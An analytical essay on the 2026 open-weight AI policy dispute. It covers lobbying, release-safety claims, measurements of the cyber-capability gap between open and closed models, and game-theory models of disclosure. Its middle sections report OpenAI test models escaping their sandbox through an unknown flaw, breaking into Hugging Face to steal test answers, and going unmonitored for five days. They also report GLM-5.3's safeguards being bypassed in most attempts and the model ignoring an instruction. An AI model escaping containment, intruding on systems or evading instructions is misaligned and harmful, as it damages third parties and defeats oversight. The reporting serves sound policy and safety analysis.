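On 19 July, before the letter appeared, David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. After Anthropic declined to sign, Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Amodei replied that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal".

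The evidence about private lobbying comes from anonymous sources. One source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months, but the article did not name the laboratories. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That does not necessarily contradict Amodei, because chip controls and limits on distillation also restrict Chinese rivals, and Anthropic openly supports both.

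In August Amodei answered the charge at more length, after Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm Atreides Management had signed the letter, criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models. He wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks.

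Sacks answered with his objection to "a DMV for AI" and summed up the disagreement as whether advanced AI is too powerful to distribute or too powerful to centralise. He also co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in software start-ups, and such companies gain from cheap models.

Kahn thought Sacks had presented a false choice. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow food safety and labour rules that large chains can probably comply with more cheaply than small restaurants can. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist, but a restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, whereas a developer whose open-weight model fails a test might have no way to make it safe enough, because users can remove the safeguards.

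Amodei's exemptions answer only part of Sacks's objection. They would protect start-ups and universities, whose models seldom take customers from Claude. The testing rule would still cover the capable open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, that threaten Claude's prices. Anthropic could therefore oppose a general ban on open weights and still support a rule that kept the strongest open-weight models off the market.

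Whether such a rule would be justified depends on how dangerous those models are, not on Anthropic's revenue. A test could show that an open model adds little risk, and Amodei wrote that nobody should decide the question in advance. He also mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training methods that might make open weights safer. If those methods work, more open models could pass the test, and the rule would do less to protect Anthropic's business.

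Anthropic has also supported rules that would apply to itself. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a milder version without these provisions. The tests would cost Anthropic some money, but not much for a company whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, so its support for the stricter version is modest evidence of sincerity.

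### How OpenAI came to sign

OpenAI's public statements changed within about a week. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that on 17 July Ball called Kimi K3 a very good model but wrote that the open approach risked making AI "ungovernable". Ball added that he might accept the open release of a model with K3's level of added risk. Semafor reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

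An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in the same article that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI did not explain how that framework would work. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". He also said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models. OpenAI joined the letter within a day of its launch, and TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that it did so quietly.

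The simplest explanation is that OpenAI gave up very little by signing. The letter did not commit any company to publish a model or to oppose testing, and it accepted legal action against unlawful distillation, which OpenAI also wanted. OpenAI could sign and keep lobbying for a national framework that suited it. Refusing brought criticism, and Anthropic, which did not sign, became the main target that weekend.

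OpenAI also had interests on both sides. When it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Brockman called them "complementary" to its other products, according to Fortune (2025). A ban on releasing open weights would have covered any successor. A ban on Chinese models alone would have helped OpenAI, but Forlini suggested that the company might fear giving the government power over which models may be sold. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that month the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks.

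Fear of government power cannot fully explain who signed, because Anthropic had suffered more from that power and still refused to sign. Anthropic has no open-weight product comparable to gpt-oss, and it disputed the letter's claims about safety. OpenAI signed the statement that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, days after Ball had worried publicly that open models would be ungovernable. A company of several thousand people can include people with both views. Sam Altman wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, but that not everyone there agreed, as Willison recorded.

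In August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides. OpenAI backed investment in open models while its researchers helped write "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Amodei and more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition by 2 August. It concerned the speed of development, not the release of weights, so a person could consistently sign both the petition and the open-weights letter.

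The prediction for OpenAI, "Refuse", was another miss. A careful forecaster might have chosen "Divided" in advance, since OpenAI's gpt-oss models and its record of opposing new laws from 2023 to 2025 were both known before July. But almost any company has some interest on each side, so a rule that allows switching to "Divided" whenever it fails predicts very little.

### Did the business shape the belief, or the belief the business?

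Anthropic sells closed models, so its refusal to defend open ones seems to fit the prediction. But the causation could run the other way, because people who think it is dangerous to publish strong models have good reason to found a company that keeps its models closed. Economists call this an identification problem because the data fit both explanations and cannot show which is true.

Suppose 100 people are about to found AI companies, and 20 of them already believe that publishing strong models is dangerous. Those 20 all choose to sell closed models. Of the other 80, 20 also sell closed models because they expect to earn more that way, and 60 publish their weights. The 20 who believed publishing was dangerous later warn about open weights, so half of the closed-model founders do and none of the others do. An observer might conclude that selling closed models makes people warn about danger,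 but these founders held that belief before they chose what to sell.

The same sorting can happen on the other side, since somebody who thinks openness makes AI safer is more likely to join Hugging Face than Anthropic. The non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI signed the letter with much less money at stake than Nvidia, and the Center for AI Policy asked for restrictions in 2024 with no model to sell. So people can support or oppose restrictions without a large commercial reason.

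Evidence from before a company existed can help separate the explanations. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 and had almost nothing to sell. He and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. This suggests that at least some of Anthropic's founders were concerned about releasing models before they started the business. Their level of concern may have changed since, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has more reason to hold on to a convenient belief than a small laboratory did.

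Changes within one company are also evidence, because its leaders stay the same while its commercial interest shifts. Meta and Mistral both changed course when their market positions or business plans changed, and Zuckerberg's view of safety changed too. These cases suggest that a company's commercial interest influences its policy and, in Meta's case, perhaps also the reasons it gives.

Altman's remark about the wrong side of history suggests a mixture of sincere belief and commercial interest. OpenAI's staff already disagreed about open release, and competition from DeepSeek made the case for it more useful to the company. Commercial pressure may often determine which of several sincere views becomes official policy.

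One could predict from either Anthropic's business interests or its beliefs that it will resist unrestricted release of the strongest models, but only the business explanation would justify calling its safety argument a pretext. Anthropic's leaders have not yet faced the test that Meta's and Mistral's did, because the company has always sold closed models and has recently been among the top developers. If it fell well behind and still argued for the same limits on open weights, the belief explanation would become much more likely.

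## Which claims about release safety can be tested

A regulator can check some of the claims Anthropic or Nvidia makes about open weights without knowing why the company holds its view. A test can settle a claim about what a model does today, such as whether it refuses to help with a break-in. A claim about what will happen after a release, such as how many criminals will use the model, is a forecast. No test can settle whether cheap, private AI is worth a small chance of disaster, because that is a value judgement.

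Many statements in the dispute mix these kinds of claims. A company that calls a model too dangerous to publish is making a claim about what the model can do, a prediction about how people will use it, and a judgment about how much danger is too much. The table sorts four claims that companies made in 2026.

| Claim | Who makes it | Who gains if people believe it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
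| Safeguards on downloadable models do not hold | Anthropic | Closed developers | Testable |
| Open models help defenders more than attackers | Nvidia, Hugging Face | Chipmakers, hosts, model libraries | Mostly a forecast |
| Open models trail closed ones by only a few months | Both sides | Either side, depending on what follows from it | Testable for today's gap, a forecast for next year's |
| Closed models are safer because owners can monitor and withdraw them | Anthropic, OpenAI | Closed developers | Partly testable, partly a value judgement |

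### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to the harm people can already do. Suppose criminals cause $100 million of damage a month with the tools they have, and would cause $130 million if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk is $30 million a month. If another developer would publish an equally capable model five months later anyway, the first release adds $150 million in total. If defenders could use the model to prevent $20 million of damage a month, the net harm over the five months falls to $50 million.

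Tests can supply only part of an estimate of the damage from releasing a model. A laboratory can measure how many simulated break-ins the model completes and compare the result with those of older models, but the damage also depends on how many criminals use the model, how quickly companies fix their software and when the next model arrives.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights also depends on what help attackers can already get from closed models. An equally good open model adds little for an attacker who can already get full help from a closed one, but it adds a lot if the closed model's safeguards work. People who disagree about marginal risk may therefore be disagreeing about how well those safeguards work.

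Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in harm. If ten releases in a row each raise criminal damage by 3%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by about a third. The thresholds that NTIA wanted the government to fix in advance would avoid this problem if they measured a model's total ability rather than its gain over the latest rival.

### Safeguards after a download

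A downloaded copy of a model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests, but not the owner's filters, monitoring or bans. People who have the weights can often reverse the refusal training easily.

When Z.ai launched its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company also held back the weights for about two weeks and gave early access only to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

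Anthropic published the study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but can also help defenders.

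Anthropic gains if people believe that GLM-5.3 resists misuse less than Claude, because the two models compete. But testers with no competing model to sell have also found little resistance from open models. Irregular, an AI security company, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks, and it refused none (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't entirely independent of them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of two earlier open models.

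Readers have to rely more on Anthropic's word for its finding about Claude. A model that resists simple techniques may also fail against a patient attacker. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has documented hackers who used AI to run break-ins.

Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on its own has better support. Fasano and colleagues quote the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which on 17 September judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself reports a similar gain on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3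 scored 54.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

### Defenders, attackers and the breach of Hugging Face

Nvidia and Hugging Face both argue that open models strengthen defence, and both earn more if people use open models. Their best example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure their maximum hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found and used a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched programs for it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its servers and took the answers.

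Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. To investigate, it needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, many of which contained real attack commands. It first sent them to closed models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Forlini (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually have taken. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains.

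Each side found support in the episode. Nvidia argued that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own machines are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most", Axios reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said AI safety would be solved through broad access for every defender. OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams more help from its closed models. In August, weeks after OpenAI's own models had carried out the breach, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His warning linked to Z.ai's launch page for GLM-5.3.

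The breach is useful evidence that strict filters can get in a defender's way, because an open model did work that the closed models refused to do. This is a narrower point than Nvidia's. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends planning for the problem before an attack. But closed developers can remove part of the obstacle by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the breach. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

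Hugging Face also had engineers and computers that most victims lack. GLM-5.2's successor has 753 billion weights and the same design, so a small company could not run either model on an ordinary office machine. Closed models can help defenders without being widely released. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview and says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

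None of this measures what attackers gain. Saxe argues that a private AI model could help criminals with many parts of their work at once, including breaking in, staying hidden and spreading through a network. Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic's GLM-5.3 study on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Lambert builds open models, and Anthropic had not asked for a ban, but his observation is still relevant because a large, immediate wave of attacks would have been hard to miss.

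A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using GLM-5.3. Three days after the July attack ended, Hugging Face still did not know whether a closed or an open model had carried it out. The public found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and announced the result, which a criminal running GLM-5.3 privately will not do.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Investigators could record the AI tools they find in real attacks, and software companies could report whether they repair flaws before anyone exploits them. This evidence would apply only to hacking, however. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Biology, which worries Amodei more, may favour attackers even if software favours defenders.

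### Measuring the gap in months

To estimate how far an open model trails closed ones, testers find the earlier closed model that performed about as well and count the months between the two releases. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and with simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI combines the results of several tests into one score.

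| Tester and subject | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
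| CAISI, all abilities | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

AISI's internal tests measured a gap on hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The American government wants American models to lead, so CAISI may have a reason to overstate their advantage, but the British institute reached the same four-month figure on hacking. AISI said it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

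How models compare depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about level with the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Harder tests showed a clear gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the most cyber-capable American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

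| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can compromise a small, weakly defended company's network without human help once someone gives it access. Real networks are harder to attack because they have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacks.

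GLM-5.3 came closer a month later. It narrowly led the closed models in Z.ai's own tests of finding flaws, at 84.5% against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, but trailed on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0%. The gap differs in other kinds of work. KrASIA reported that an independent test of difficult programming projects ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts its general knowledge well below that of other top models.

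Memorised code can also inflate the scores. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. When Irregular forbade it to write out code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so their scores are affected too, though not necessarily to the same extent. Memorisation affects Irregular's simulated attacks less, because they require a model to carry out a long operation. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of those thirteen scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models.

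The consequences of the gap between open and closed models can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them. GLM-5.3 seems to have done so within five months. Blanco reports that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. If the gap stays at four months, defenders now have to prepare for a much stronger attacker in the same amount of time.

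Both sides cite the short gap between closed and open models. Amodei offers it as a reason to limit distillation. People who favour open release can use it to argue that open models are good enough for most customers, or that restricting them would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The measurements partly support each of these arguments, but they can't show how much a few months of delay are worth.

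### Monitoring and withdrawal

Closed developers can withdraw a model. After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype and stopped its own researchers from using it. A month earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 when the American government restricted who could use it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's suspension, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so customers who lost Fable could download a model that no one could withdraw.

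AISI counts this permanence as a benefit of open weights as well as a danger, since a hospital that builds its records system on a downloaded model knows that the supplier cannot change or discontinue it. People who agree on all the facts about withdrawal can still disagree about whether the hospital's need for a stable model matters more than being able to stop a criminal from using one.

Monitoring is harder to judge. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after that announcement, when employees saw signs over the following weekend. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true, but either way OpenAI did not stop its models during the five days they were breaking into another company.

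OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that watch its customers, so the episode provides little evidence about how well those filters work. It does show that a company can own a model without anyone watching it closely. OpenAI's later technical report lists improvements including better monitoring and alerts, checks on the models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents, which suggests that OpenAI saw weaknesses in all of these areas.

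Monitoring has caught misuse before, including by the state hackers that OpenAI described in 2024. The owner of a closed model can also improve poor monitoring, which publishers of weights can't do. Closed developers are therefore right that they have more control. Whether that control makes a particular closed model safer depends on how well its owner uses it, and on whether the model is more dangerous than any that developers were willing to publish.

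### What an outsider can check

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests of its safeguards, without having to trust Anthropic, Z.ai or any government. An outsider can also confirm that a published model is permanent by keeping a copy.

Claims about closed models are harder to check than claims about open ones. A researcher can send requests to Claude, but Anthropic can block the account or change the safeguards between tests. Only the developer can turn off the safeguards to show what the underlying model can do, and the British and American institutes needed that done to compare Kimi K3 with its American rivals. An outsider can therefore measure an open model's capabilities without help, but needs the closed developer's cooperation to fully measure the gap between the two.

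Outsiders know least about monitoring. The public learned that OpenAI had lost control of its models when a company the models had broken into announced the break-in. OpenAI has since asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, and the two organisations plan to publish the terms of their work. Those terms matter because OpenAI holds most of the records they would need to see.

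Nobody can yet verify that open models help defenders more than attackers. Defenders such as Hugging Face can describe how an open model helped them, but attackers keep their records private, and victims often cannot tell which model the attackers used.

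## How far to discount a speaker with a stake

Outsiders cannot yet check whether open models help defenders more than attackers, so a regulator who needs an answer has to decide how far to trust the companies that offer one. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it would prevent more harm than it caused. A chipmaker then writes in to oppose the ban.

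The chipmaker would lose sales under the ban, so it would probably object whether or not the ban is warranted. Say it would object to 80% of warranted bans and 95% of unwarranted ones. If 300 of 1,000 such bans are warranted, the chipmaker objects to 240 of those and to 665 of the 700 unwarranted ones. Only 240 of the 905 bans it objects to are warranted, so its objection lowers the regulator's estimate that a ban is warranted from 30% to about 27%.

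The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should count. It is the probability of the statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84. A ratio of 1 would mean the statement carried no information. To update a belief, the regulator multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and multiplying by 0.84 gives odds of 0.36, which is again a 27% chance.

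If the same chipmaker supported the ban, the regulator should give its position much more weight, because the chipmaker would support 20% of warranted bans and only 5% of unwarranted ones. The table also includes a closed developer with the opposite interest, which would support 95% of warranted bans and 80% of unwarranted ones.

| What the regulator hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the ban is warranted |
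|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30% |
| The chipmaker opposes the ban | 0.84 | 27% |
| The chipmaker supports the ban | 4 | 63% |
| The closed developer supports the ban | 1.19 | 34% |
| The closed developer opposes the ban | 0.25 | 10% |
| The chipmaker opposes it and the closed developer supports it | 1 | 30% |

These probabilities are invented, and a real regulator could not look them up, because that would require a list of past bans that everyone agreed were warranted. A company's record of objections is a rough substitute. If a company has objected to every rule of this kind, its next objection has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

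### Ten objections from one interest

If ten companies object to the ban and the regulator treats their objections as independent, the ratio of 0.84 applies ten times. The combined ratio is 0.18, which cuts the chance that the ban is warranted to about 7%. This assumes that once we know whether the ban is warranted, one company's stance doesn't help us predict another's.

That assumption fails if all ten companies object because the ban would cost them the same kind of sales. In the extreme case, the regulator could predict the other nine objections from the first, and the figure stays at 27%. Most real cases lie in between. If the ten companies belong to three groups that judged the ban separately, the regulator should end up at about 20%.

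The July 2026 letter had more than 270 signatories. If each signature counted as independent evidence with a ratio of 0.84, the chance that a ban was warranted would fall below one in a hundred billion billion. No joint letter justifies that much certainty. The organisers also asked companies to sign a prewritten text, so the signatures are weaker evidence of what each company would have said unprompted.

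### Statements against interest

The chipmaker's support for a ban moves the regulator by 33 points, while its opposition moves the regulator by only three, because the regulator expected opposition. Its support is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that would lose the speaker money or advantage if people acted on it. American federal courts similarly make an exception for such statements. They normally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent person said, but they admit some statements so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true.

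Several statements in the 2026 dispute fit the definition, including Dean Ball's doubt that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance and Anthropic's opposition to a ban on American businesses using Chinese models.

The regulator can overrate such statements by misjudging the speaker's interest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chipmaker gains from the ban, perhaps because it owns a large share of a closed developer, and would then behave as the closed developer does in the table. Its support now moves the regulator to 43% instead of 63%. This mistake is realistic, since in the earlier pricing example a cloud company with a thin margin gained from a ban once it owned a tenth of the closed developer.

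A company may also concede a small point to gain credibility on a larger one. Anthropic's opposition to a ban on Chinese models makes its support for compulsory testing more persuasive, and testing could protect Claude from its strongest open-weight rivals. Both positions may be sincere, but the regulator should consider whether, taken together, they serve the company's interest. A single surprising remark from an employee is weaker evidence than an official position, because large companies have thousands of employees and journalists notice the ones who disagree with their employer.

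### Talk that nobody can check

A company that knows how dangerous a model is can tell the regulator. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much such talk can convey when the speaker faces no penalty for lying and nobody can verify the claim. Economists call this cheap talk. In the paper's model, a speaker who knows the truth addresses a listener who understands the speaker's interest and chooses an action that affects them both. The speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more alike.

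*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version that we can apply to chipmakers. The danger of open-weight models is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants rules whose strictness matches the danger, and the chipmaker wants them looser by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the rules it wants and the rules it gets.

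Suppose b is 0.1. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the chipmaker would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.6. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the chipmaker would understate by more, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative. But the chipmaker can honestly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator responds to "below" with a strictness of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the middle of each range. When the danger is 0.7, the chipmaker wants 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.35 at any lower danger and 0.85 at any higher danger, so it has no reason to lie. Even this two-way message cuts the regulator's average squared error by 63%.

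A speaker's messages can distinguish N ranges only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b measures how far the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's. The maximum number of ranges therefore falls quickly as b grows.

| Gap between the chipmaker's and the regulator's preferred strictness (b) | Most ranges the chipmaker can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
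| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) |

The ranges also have unequal widths. When the chipmaker says that the danger is above 0.7, it narrows the possibilities to less than a third of the scale, whereas its reassurance leaves more than two thirds open. A closed developer that wants rules stricter by 0.1 can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3, so its reassurance is more precise than its alarm. The regulator should therefore pay more attention when Nvidia says the danger is high or Anthropic says it is low than when each takes its expected side.

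Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found some incorrect statements in the original proof, but repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

The model is less reliable when a company wants the same outcome however dangerous open weights are. If a closed developer's profit depends on a ban, it might want one at every level of danger, and its statement that open weights are dangerous would then carry no information. The regulator also has to know the size of b, which is hard to estimate for a company such as Google that earns money at most layers of the stack. The speaker must know the truth too, but nobody at Nvidia or Anthropic knows how many criminals will use a future model.

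Wolitzky describes how a speaker who always wants the same thing can still be informative. In the example, a seller has two products, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which product the buyer chooses, so it can honestly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. Similarly, if a regulator will require one of two tests, one for hacking and one for biological weapons, and both would cost a developer the same, the regulator can reasonably ask the developer which danger is greater. But a small difference in cost could bias the answer, and Wolitzky doubts that this kind of honesty is robust.

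In theory, a regulator could get the truth from two informed companies by threatening that, if their accounts differ, it will impose a rule they both hate. Wolitzky admits that such a rule may not exist. A chipmaker and a closed developer might both hate a limit on all AI training, but an agency could hardly defend that limit in court by saying that the two companies' comments disagreed.

### Evidence that companies can show or withhold

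A company often has evidence that the regulator can verify, such as test results. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studies "games of persuasion", in which an interested party, such as a salesman, tries to influence a decision by choosing which information to provide. The interested party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a developer has counted how many of ten simulated break-ins its open-weight model completes with its safeguards removed. Every total from zero to ten is equally likely, and the developer wants the regulator to believe that the total is low. If the regulator assumed that silent developers had an average total of five, every developer with four or fewer would publish. The silent developers would then have totals between five and ten, or 7.5 on average, so those with five, six or seven would publish too. The same reasoning continues until only a developer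 with ten stays silent, so the regulator can infer that a silent developer's total is ten.

This works only if publishing is free and the regulator knows that the developer has results. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) uses an idea from a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, in which a speaker may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Let p be the chance that a developer has tested its model, and let results be spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very dangerous). The regulator's estimate after silence is (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p, and developers with results worse than that estimate hide them.

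If three quarters of developers run the test, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer is 0.67, and half of the silent developers are hiding something. If 96% run it, the estimate rises to 0.83, and four in five silent developers are hiding something. Requiring developers to run a standard test would therefore reveal information even if they could keep the results private, as long as the regulator knew they had run it.

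According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that when several interested parties hold the evidence, everything is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that rivals matter most to a regulator who learns only what people disclose and infers nothing from their silence.

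Chip sellers and closed developers often meet this condition. Nvidia wants the regulator to know if an open model is harmless, and Anthropic wants it to know about any dangers. Anthropic has tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and published the results. But the condition fails for facts that would hurt both sides. If tests showed that every leading model, open or closed, needed expensive new safeguards, neither a closed developer nor a chipmaker that depends on rapid AI growth would be eager to publish the results. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, so a legislator who relied on those three would have heard little in its favour.

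Competition can even reduce what companies reveal if each has evidence only about its own product. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, each of two drug companies has a 20% chance of having a very effective drug. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to be very effective. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from a company.

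| | Rival stays silent | Rival publishes its results |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays silent | 25% | 40% |
| Company publishes its results | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, so both stay silent and each sells to 25%. If both published, each would sell to 34% and patients would know more. The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would gladly reveal how good or bad its rival's product is.

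Competitors can find the flaws in an open-weight model themselves. But two closed developers each know the weaknesses of their own monitoring, which puts them in much the same position as the drug companies. A regulator who relies on competitors to point out each other's flaws will therefore hear more about the dangers of open models than of closed ones.

Publishing test results can also do harm, by revealing trade secrets to competitors or attack methods to criminals. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure has a downside for the company disclosing, each company publishes less if it expects others to publish more. A developer with fairly good results might stay silent to avoid the harm, although the regulator then thinks worse of its model than it deserves. If the developer expects another company's evidence to move the regulator towards the truth anyway, it has less reason to publish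 its own. Adding a second company, even one with the opposite interest, can therefore leave the regulator worse off.

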